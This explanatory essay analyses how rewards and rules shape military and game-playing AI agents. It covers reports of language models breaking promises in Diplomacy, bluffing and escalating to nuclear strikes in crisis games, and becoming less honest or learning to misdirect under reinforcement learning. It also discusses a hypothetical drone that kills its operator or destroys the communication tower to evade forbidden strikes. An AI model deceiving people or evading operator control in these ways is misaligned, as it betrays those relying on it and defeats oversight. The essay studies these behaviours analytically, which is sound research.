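Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at. The winning agent, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed, and veered off at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Falco shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who never got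 a shot at it.

US training rules forbid these attacks. Pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out nearly head-on shots. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the simulation left these rules out and that, according to Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger could therefore copy Falco, but he said that habits he had formed under the rules made him uncomfortable doing so. Falco also knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft at every moment, while Banger flew in a virtual-reality headset. The 5–0 score reflects these advantages as well as the tactic.

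Heron's agents learned the head-on attack without being programmed to make it. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, describes a simple reward based mainly on how directly the agent pointed at its target and how far away the target was. "We never told it to shoot on the merge like that," he says, referring to the moment when two fighters meet. Heron trained its agents in a league modelled on AlphaStar's. Darcey thinks that as the agents got better at conventional manoeuvring, they all struggled to get a steady shot, and more fights ended in draws. Agents that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron picked the winners.

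A hypothetical example shows why draws would have this effect. Suppose a conventional fight between equals ends in a win 10 per cent of the time, a loss 10 per cent and a draw 80 per cent, while a head-on attack wins 55 per cent and loses 45. A league that ranks agents by wins will favour the head-on attack, although it loses more than four times as many aircraft. Better defence seems to have encouraged the riskier attack by removing the safer way to win, whereas in StarCraft early rushes became less common as defences improved.

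Darcey says that when opponents, including Banger, avoided the head-on pass, Falco manoeuvred behind them and shot from there. He also warns that Falco would have trouble in a two-against-two fight if it expected a human wingman to make head-on passes, because people don't. DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy agent, had a similar problem with partners from outside its own population.

### Aggressive and cautious policies in one agent

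The runner-up, built by Lockheed Martin, gives clearer evidence of how reward affects style. Pope and colleagues trained three separate policies and then a selector that switched between them up to ten times a second. All three earned rewards for hitting the opponent and penalties for being hit, but they differed in how they valued position. The reward of the policy called Control Zone contained a term that favoured being behind the opponent. The two shooter policies had a penalty for pointing away from the opponent, whatever side they were on. Pope and colleagues' formulas give these values for position alone:

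| Position | Control Zone | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on, both pointing at each other | −1 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, flying away from it | −1 | −1 |

Control Zone's reward treated a head-on pass as being as bad as being chased, while the shooters' rewards treated it as being as good as sitting on the opponent's tail. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. According to Darcey, Falco's reward also depended on the angle and distance to the target, which may be why its league could find the head-on attack.

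The aggressive shooter weighted a hit at 1,000 feet twice as heavily as one at 2,900 feet, so it took the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counter-move. The conservative shooter weighted both equally and tried to keep a position from which it could keep scoring. It was also quicker to evade distant shots.

Pope and colleagues tried several rewards for the selector. One counted only hits given and received. Another added small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low. With the same three policies to choose from, the selectors had these results in 300 games:

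| Selector's reward | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only | 150 | 91 | 59 |
| Hits and both penalties, shorter training | 179 | 61 | 60 |
| Hits and both penalties, longer training | 184 | 58 | 58 |

With the penalties, the agent had about 30 more wins and no more losses, so it turned draws into wins without taking more damage. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because the starting positions in training also differed slightly.

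Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, with shots from head-on and the side. But Falco usually shot it down in the first nose-to-nose exchange, though often with little health left itself. Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking.

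Pope and colleagues suspect that they taught the agent this caution by accident. To get more shooting into each training game, they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. A single exchange rarely decided a fight, so a good position for the next one was worth more than it would be in the contest. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could let a nearly beaten opponent go. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, gave Aviation Week another explanation, that Falco held its aim more steadily because it adjusted its controls less often. Both may be right. Pope and colleagues suggest that their agent's style would suit a real aircraft, where self-preservation matters more.

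### The ACE flights

AlphaDogfight was the preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that moved such agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) names four teams whose agents flew it, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. According to MeriTalk, learned agents made their first flights in December 2022 and first flew against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023.

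The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. That distance is four times the minimum in the training rules and 20 times that of Falco's closest passes. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they were still only 1.1 seconds from a collision. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told The Debrief that the learned agents never broke the training rules.

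The published accounts don't establish how the agents came to obey the limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they trained in billions of simulations under a range of rules of engagement, which suggests that at least some of the limits were part of training. The X-62A also has a safety trip system, which AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, describes as the key to testing new agents quickly. An agent may have no recorded violations because it learned from a penalty to keep its distance, or because software or a pilot would have stopped it from getting too close. Knowing the agents' reward terms would help to tell which explanation applies.

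How much the rules hurt the agents' combat performance is also unknown. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, withheld the results as classified and told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won would miss the nuance of the testing. A fair test would run the same agent with and without the 500-foot limit against the same opponents. Comparing Falco with the ACE agents can't replace that test because they differ in too many other ways.

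### Wargames on hexagonal maps

A pilot in a dogfight has little choice about whether to fight, but a ground commander can hold a position and wait. Palma, Santos and Dias (2025), in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained agents for two-player board wargames. The winner is the player who controls more of the tiles that carry victory points after a fixed number of turns. When units fight, each side adds up its strength, adjusted for terrain, and the weaker side loses its strongest unit.

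The agents learned only from the outcomes of games they played against themselves, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero. The researchers tested them against Goal Rush, a scripted opponent that sends every unit towards the nearest victory tile and attacks anything in the way with all available units.

In one scenario on a five-by-five board, one side had two infantry units and the other had one, behind a line of mountains. The same network learned to play both sides. With the stronger side it beat Goal Rush in all 250 games. With the weaker side it won none but drew 70.4 per cent, whereas a player choosing moves at random drew about 4 per cent. Palma and colleagues report that the weaker player learned to hold a good defensive position and wait for a mistake. Both sides had the same reward, so the difference in style came from their strength and position.

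On random maps with equal forces, the agent won 92.8 per cent of games when it moved first and 80.4 per cent when it moved second. The first player received its reinforcements first and could sometimes make a position indefensible. In several such games, the agent's best option was to abandon the defence and counter-attack the enemy's victory tile for a draw.

These results come from tiny battles against weak opponents, and networks trained on the five-by-five board performed much worse on larger ones. The study does show that an agent rewarded only for the outcome, with no penalty for losses, can learn restraint when restraint improves that outcome.

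### Learned managers and scripted soldiers

Combat simulations for the armed forces have more units and more complicated scoring. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), Black, of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, and Darken, of the Naval Postgraduate School, describe a system that combines learning with hand-written rules. A learned manager assigns an area of the map to each group of three units, and scripts then decide how the units move and fight.

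Each side has six or nine units on a ten-by-ten map with one or two cities. A side scores a point for each point of damage it inflicts and loses one for each point it suffers. Holding the cities earns a side 24 points in total per phase (one side's turn). A unit starts with 100 strength points, so holding the cities for a little over four phases earns as many points as wiping out a unit.

The manager's training reward was more cautious than this score. With $R$ for the group's score, $P$ for a penalty of 25 points when two managers choose the same area, $S$ for the group's current strength and $S_0$ for its original strength, the reward for a decision was

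$$\max(R-P,\,0)\times\frac{S}{S_0},$$

with a bonus of 25 at the end of the game. Take a manager that starts with 300 strength points. An invented attack inflicts 150 points of damage and costs 60, for a score of 90. Waiting in a better position inflicts 80 and costs nothing, for a score of 80. The game's score favours the attack, but the training reward multiplies 90 by 0.8, which gives 72, and so favours waiting.

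The formula can also encourage recklessness. Because the reward never falls below zero, scores of −10 and −300 earn the same amount before the bonus. A group that is certain to score below zero has no immediate reason to limit its losses, although losing strength will reduce its later rewards.

Black and Darken tested three designs against a scripted opponent in 100,000 games for each of five training runs. A learned manager directing scripted units averaged 490 points, the script playing against itself averaged −0.9, and a learned policy controlling each unit directly averaged −603. Black and Darken attribute the last result to the problem being too large for the agent to master in 10 million training steps. The learned manager's average ranged from 13 to 692 between runs. The test battles used the same random seeds as the training battles, so the results give little indication of performance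 in unfamiliar battles.

The designers scripted the units' readiness to fight. A unit on its way to its area attacks any enemy in range instead of moving on, and once it arrives it again checks for targets before doing anything else. If the hybrid attacked at every opportunity, it would therefore mostly be following a rule. Black and Darken write that the manager can concentrate on where to fight, when to mass forces and when to avoid contact, but they don't report how often it did any of these.

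### AGAMOTTO

The US Army has also tried learned agents as a planning aid for junior leaders. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, gave a simulated squad of about ten soldiers the task "attack to destroy", which in army usage means making an enemy force ineffective. An enemy squad of the same size was in a model of a training village in California. The reward had these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
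| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each own soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

Each game lasted at most 5,000 decisions. Corbett trained five variants for two and a half to four hours each on one desktop computer, to match the time a squad leader might have for planning.

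| Variant | Average reward | Enemies killed per game | Own losses per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter learning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The three variants with the highest rewards neither killed an enemy nor lost a soldier. Corbett attributes this to training settling early on a route that was better than similar routes but far from the best one.

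The reward itself may have contributed. An agent that moved closer to the enemy with each of its 5,000 decisions would collect 10 points without firing a shot, while destroying the enemy squad without loss is worth 9.5 and ends the game. The bonus for moving closer is the same whatever the distance covered, so a very slow approach earns as much per decision as a fast one. A squad that steps forward and then back gains a net 0.0012 points, so these bonuses can change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, 5 points for a victory 1,000 decisions away are worth about 0.0002 now, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from except the bonus for the next step. Corbett mentions a small penalty for each step to encourage speed, but his list of rewards doesn't include one.

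This is a conjecture, because there is no record of the squads' movements, but it fits the average rewards of about 8 with no casualties. It also shows that a reward designed for aggression can produce an agent that never fights. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably unsuitable when a plan is needed within a few hours. He proposes starting from the squad leader's own plan, much as AlphaStar started from human games, but has not yet tested this.

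### How much a loss should count

These designers had to decide how heavily an agent's own losses should weigh against the enemy's. Lockheed's selector counted hits given and received equally, and Black and Darken's simulation scores damage the same way. In AGAMOTTO, losing a soldier counts 1.11 times as much as killing one.

The effect of this weight is easiest to see in an invented case. Let the reward be

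$$\text{enemy losses}-w\times\text{own losses},$$

and give a commander three options. Attacking costs the enemy 10 units and the commander 7. Holding the position costs the enemy 3 and the commander 1. Withdrawing costs neither side anything.

| Option | $w=1$ | $w=1.5$ | $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | **3** | −0.5 | −18 |
| Hold | 2 | **1.5** | −1 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Attacking is best at $w=1$, holding at $w=1.5$ and withdrawing at $w=4$. Attacking and holding are equally good when $10-7w=3-w$, which gives $w=7/6$, or about 1.17. Holding and withdrawing are equally good at $w=3$. A designer who raised the weight from 1.1 to 1.2 would turn an attacking agent into a defensive one without changing anything else in the simulator.

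The battle, the agent and the learning method are the same in all three columns. A commander who reads only the agent's recommendation might take it for a fact about the battle, when it depends just as much on the weight. AGAMOTTO's weight of 1.11 slightly favors attacking in this example, but its agents failed to attack, so the weight shows only what a perfect learner would do.

### The story of the drone and its operator

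In 2023, news outlets reported that a simulated drone had killed its operator, but the US Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The story came from a talk at a London conference by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of the Air Force's AI testing. He described a drone with a badly designed reward, which earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator when the operator forbade some strikes. After training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that this was a thought experiment.

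It is therefore not evidence of anything an agent has learned, but the reasoning can be checked. Suppose there are ten sites worth a point each and the operator forbids strikes on four. A drone that obeys gets 6 points, and one that silences the operator first gets 10. A penalty of more than 4 points for killing the operator would make that act unprofitable, but the drone could still gain by destroying the tower. Rewarding only strikes that the operator has approved would work better, because a drone that silenced the operator would get no further approvals. The agent would also need a simulator in which the operator and the tower can be destroyed. It would need enough trial and error to learn that destroying them helps, which is not assured, since AGAMOTTO's squads did not learn how to fight the enemy they were sent to destroy.

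### No peace to break

None of these studies includes a ceasefire, a third party or political consequences for attacking. As in StarCraft, an agent has no ally to betray. It also cannot make a preemptive attack in the full sense, because it never has to judge whether a peaceful neighbour is about to strike. Falco fired its opening shots early, but at an opponent that had to destroy it to win.

The rewards would also be a poor guide to behaviour in a truce. In the loss-weight example, neither side loses anything if both keep a ceasefire, so keeping it is worth 0. Breaking it with an attack is worth $10-7w$, which is positive when $w$ is below about 1.43. An agent with equal weights would break every truce that gave it this opportunity. The formula counts enemy losses as a gain and gives peace no value, which makes little difference once a war has started.

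The truce would be worth keeping at $w=1$ if attacking carried a political cost of more than 3 points. It would also be worth keeping if a third country joined the victim and doubled the attacker's losses, since the attack would then be worth $10-14=-4$. Even in these cases, an agent that expected the enemy to attack first would have a reason to break the truce.

AGAMOTTO's agents could not have learned such distinctions, because they observed only their own position and that of their objective. An enemy that had stopped shooting would have looked the same to them as one that was still fighting. Researchers could infer from an agent's attacks whether it would start a war only if the agent could observe the enemy's recent conduct and choose not to fight. Other researchers have given language models crisis games that begin earlier, while the countries can still choose not to fight.

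## 2023 to 2026: language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have had general-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play Diplomacy and lead countries through simulated crises. Unlike AlphaStar and Diplodocus, these models were not trained to win the games. They first learned to predict text, including a great deal of writing about war and strategy. Most then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training rewards the highly rated kinds, making them more likely.

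The model's network also stays fixed while it plays, so it cannot learn from winning. If it attacks early or breaks a promise, the cause must be its earlier training, the rules or the instructions it received.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, built a crisis game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

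On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, and then gave a signal declaring what they would do and an action they actually took. Payne numbered their 30 options from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the numbers. Returning all forces to the start line is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850, and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. A side won outright once it was 5 points ahead in territory. At nuclear levels, the program sometimes moved an action up by one to three steps, as an accident that only the side responsible knew about.

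| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action went well beyond the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action fell well short of the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

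At least one side reached a score of 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and at least one reached 850 in 76 per cent. Payne describes the first figure as tactical nuclear use. It may slightly overstate that use, because a threat against cities also scores above 450. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950.

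Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Of the 268 actions at nuclear levels, including mere signalling, that had a following turn, 25 per cent were followed by de-escalation from the opponent. For actions of 450 or more, the figure was 18 per cent. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary for general readers, Payne gives the 25 per cent figure for tactical use alone, but an appendix to the full study reports de-escalation in only 4 of 28 cases of tactical use.

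### Signals that did not match

Payne treats gaps between signal and action as deception, but his measure is rough. An action matches the signal if it lies within 50 points of it. A leader who announces limited sanctions (20) and then orders artillery exchanges and air strikes (60) counts as keeping its word, while one who announces several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and then only threatens cities (850) does not.

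He also reports that Claude matched its signals in 84 per cent of cases at low levels, but exceeded them in 70 per cent of cases at middle levels and 60 per cent at high ones. He reads this as a strategy of building trust in order to exploit it. Part of the pattern may come from how he sorted the turns. His wording suggests that he grouped them by the action Claude took, and turns on which a player goes further than it announced will be more common among the high actions even if the gaps are random. The tilt was milder over all turns, with Claude exceeding its signals on 17.8 per cent and falling short on 10.5 per cent.

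According to Payne's description of the turns, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. A false signal could therefore affect only the sender's reputation in later turns, since it came too late to mislead the opponent about the current one. The two sides were rivals, not allies, so a mismatch between signal and action was a bluff or a surprise, but not a betrayal in the sense used for Diplomacy.

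The most dramatic surprise of the tournament followed an accurate signal. GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini in a game with a deadline. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it signalled several tactical nuclear strikes and chose them, and an accident then turned the strikes into strategic war. Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced.

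The forecasts also provide the evidence needed to test whether an attack was preemptive. In one scenario, each leader is told that the enemy is about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Gemini chose strategic war by turn 4, writing that the window for preemptive action was closing. Claude, with a similar briefing, opened by returning its forces to the start line because its intelligence had significant gaps. Gemini's attack fits the definition of preemption better than almost anything in the earlier games, but the scenario had supplied both the fear of attack and the idea of striking first.

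### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of them ended well before the deadline because one side won outright. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |
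| Average level of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

Without a deadline, the model tended to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed, and it kept its own actions restrained while it lost territory. With a deadline, it escalated when it was about to lose. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it justified a nuclear strike by saying that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

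The scenarios with deadlines also differed in content from the open-ended ones. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and rising powers, while two of the four with deadlines told the leader that its state or its regime faced destruction. One of those two added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without a deadline in which GPT-5.2 still held back, which would point to the deadline as the cause, but he gives no figures for them. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

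Payne hypothesizes that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate that pressure can overcome. He had no access to OpenAI's training and did not compare versions of a model with and without RLHF, but some details fit his explanation. Even in its most extreme choices, GPT-5.2 stopped short of 1,000 and limited its strikes to military targets. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games that Payne and a colleague ran in 2025, earlier OpenAI models were also highly cooperative, which hurt their results against hostile opponents.

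Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Google also train their models on human preferences, and Claude and Gemini used nuclear weapons more readily. Any player trying to avoid defeat also has a reason to play differently near a deadline. A losing side that waits may still recover while turns remain, but it gains nothing by holding back on the last turn. For the same reason, a Go program rewarded for winning takes bigger risks when it is behind.

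### What the rules rewarded

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher escalation level gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two levels. A threat against cities counted as 350 until either side used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 afterwards. Against an opponent at 100, the first nuclear strike therefore tripled the threat's effect by widening the gap from 250 to 750. The models were not shown these numbers, but they had access to the territorial balance and could track which actions changed it.

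Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that models may learn in training to escalate but not to give way. The game's rules are a simpler explanation for much of this behavior. A model that conceded lost territory to any opponent who conceded less, and the scoring did not reward a settlement or the lives it saved. The models' refusal to concede in this game is therefore weak evidence of what they would do where peace had value.

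*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi and colleagues, 2023) rewards players for peace. Each year, a player receives one Welfare Point for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of its units. Reaching 18 centres does not win the game, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible before a fixed final year. Earlier researchers had included other players' results in an agent's reward, but here each player still tries to raise only its own score, which it can do by disarming.

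Suppose two neighbours hold five centres each with ten years left. If both disband all their units, each earns 50 points. If one instead keeps five units for two years, captures the other's undefended centres and then disarms, it earns nothing for two years and 10 points a year for the remaining eight, a total of 80. Keeping two defenders each might prevent this, but would lower each player's score by 20 points over the ten years. Both players benefit from peace, but they benefit from disarming completely only if they can trust one another or punish an attack.

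Mukobi and colleagues prove that the game has cooperative equilibria and report that players fought less than in standard Diplomacy. Language models with no training for the game could cooperate in it, but defecting players could exploit them. The models had not learned from the points, so the new rules could influence them only through the description in their instructions. The researchers measured players' scores and did not systematically analyse the messages, so the experiment shows that rules can reduce fighting but not whether they reduce lying.

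### Broken promises in ordinary Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf models play standard Diplomacy with messages. Unlike Cicero, which needed a planner and thousands of human games, these models received only a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and space for a private diary. The model under test always played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

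To measure betrayal, the researchers ran eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent. Qwen3 and Mistral-Small were in between. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

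| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack (defence) | 18.9% | 49.3% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| Not to interfere (neutrality) | 10.4% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 23.2% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The overall rates overstate betrayal because they count a failure to act as a broken promise. A player that promises a joint attack and then doesn't attack lets its partner down, but it is less aggressive than it promised to be. Some failures must be mistakes, because the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The first two rows come closest to betrayal in the ordinary sense, and on those measures Kimi K2 broke its promises between two and three times as often as Gemini.

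Kimi K2 also promised far more joint attacks than the others, but this explains little of its rate of broken promises. If it had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each kind at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48 per cent. The judging adds uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three runs of the judge agreed 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 68 per cent expected by chance. The rates also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, which was a share of all its messages, not of its promises.

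Instructions had a large effect on aggression. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to stay put 58.9 per cent of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three stages, without changing the networks, and the share fell to 24.1 per cent. The final prompt described units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". With it, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three out of ten.

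Exchanging messages may make some models less aggressive. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. In games with messages, it finished only 0.65 points ahead of Kimi K2, well within chance. Without messages, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. They did not test this directly, and the difference could also be because Kimi K2 gained more from talking.

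### Lying without training to win

Other games separate betrayal from bluffing more clearly. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which language models declare their intentions for the next turn and can attack one another. The share of dishonest declarations was 44 per cent without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. Most of these were bluffs, in which a player announced an attack but didn't make it, or diversions, in which it attacked a different target from the one announced. Permission doubled diversions from 17 to 34 per cent but hardly changed the rate of attacks after a declaration of peace, which the researchers call backstabs.

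Language models can also lie more or less often as a game goes on, although their weights stay fixed. *When Agents Lie* (2026) follows models over ten rounds of six games. In one of them, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Claude broke its commitment every time in the first round and 6 per cent of the time in the second, then settled between 12 and 28 per cent. GPT broke its commitments 90 to 100 per cent of the time throughout. The researchers caution that such changes could reflect quirks of the prompt rather than strategic learning.

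### Training language models to win

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups directly tested how reinforcement learning changes a language model's conduct by training the model on a game's results and comparing its conduct before and after. They mostly used bargaining and hidden-role games. The studies described here do not measure aggression, because their games have prices, votes and secret identities but no armies. They therefore can't show whether training to win would make a language model attack sooner or destroy more than it needs to.

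The clearest result on deception comes from bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained language models as buyers or sellers with incomplete information, rewarding each model for its own gain from the deal. The trained models bargained harder and became less honest, whichever role they had trained in. Honesty fell even though nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training included an anchor to the original model, similar in purpose to the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play. Another language model judged honesty, so the size of the measured fall depends on how well it judged.

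When one model trained on both sides of the bargain through self-play, the two sides together ended up with less than untrained models did. The researchers traced the loss to the offers, which went past the point at which the other side should walk away. The wording stayed bland, so checking only the messages for lies would miss the problem. In a hypothetical sale of a car worth 8,000 to the seller and 10,000 to the buyer, a price of 9,000 gives each a gain of 1,000. If the seller insists on 10,500 and the buyer refuses, the sale falls through and the combined gain of 2,000 is lost.

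Social deduction games give weaker evidence, because their rules require some players to mislead the rest. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the others vote to remove suspects. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded models only when their side won. This training was unstable. In Werewolf the average reward climbed to about 0.88, then fell to 0.38, and in Avalon, a related game, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

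One Avalon role, the Assassin, did improve steadily. The Assassin belongs to the hidden evil team and can still win at the end by naming Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable answers during the game and focused on the final guess. Such answers could help it hide, but it may have given them because talking did not affect the reward. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether its answers were false.

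Zhang and colleagues also rewarded a player directly for misdirection. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the wolf is and wins with the wolf. It earned a reward when the others voted for an innocent player of its choice. The rate at which votes landed on the chosen target rose for all five models, by between 2.1 and 28.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a language model to turn a group against an innocent player. Because misdirection was rewarded directly, the result doesn't show that a model would learn it from a reward for winning alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion could increase a model's influence without making what it says any truer.

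A hidden player may also learn tactics that work only against the opponents it trained with. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports win rates before and after reinforcement learning against a training opponent, Gemma-3-27B, and a model the players had not faced in training, Qwen3.8-27B.

| | Against the training opponent | Against the unfamiliar model |
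|---|---|---|
| Hidden side | 51.9% to 74.4% | 37.5%, unchanged |
| Majority side | 44.4% to 61.1% | 40.8% to 57.2% |

The ability to find liars carried over to a new opponent, but the ability to win as a liar did not. The researchers suggest that the deception had adapted to the first opponent, much as BRBot's friendly signals worked better on agents that imitated people than on people. However, these results are win rates, and a hidden player can win more often without lying more.

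In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured the company a model represented did not significantly increase how often the model deceived. The experiments covered a few openly available models and a modest number of conversations, so a real increase could have escaped notice. The study also found that training can change how well deception works separately from how often it happens. Honesty training, which taught models to imitate the best of several sampled answers, significantly reduced deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reduce deception over whole conversations instead of single answers.
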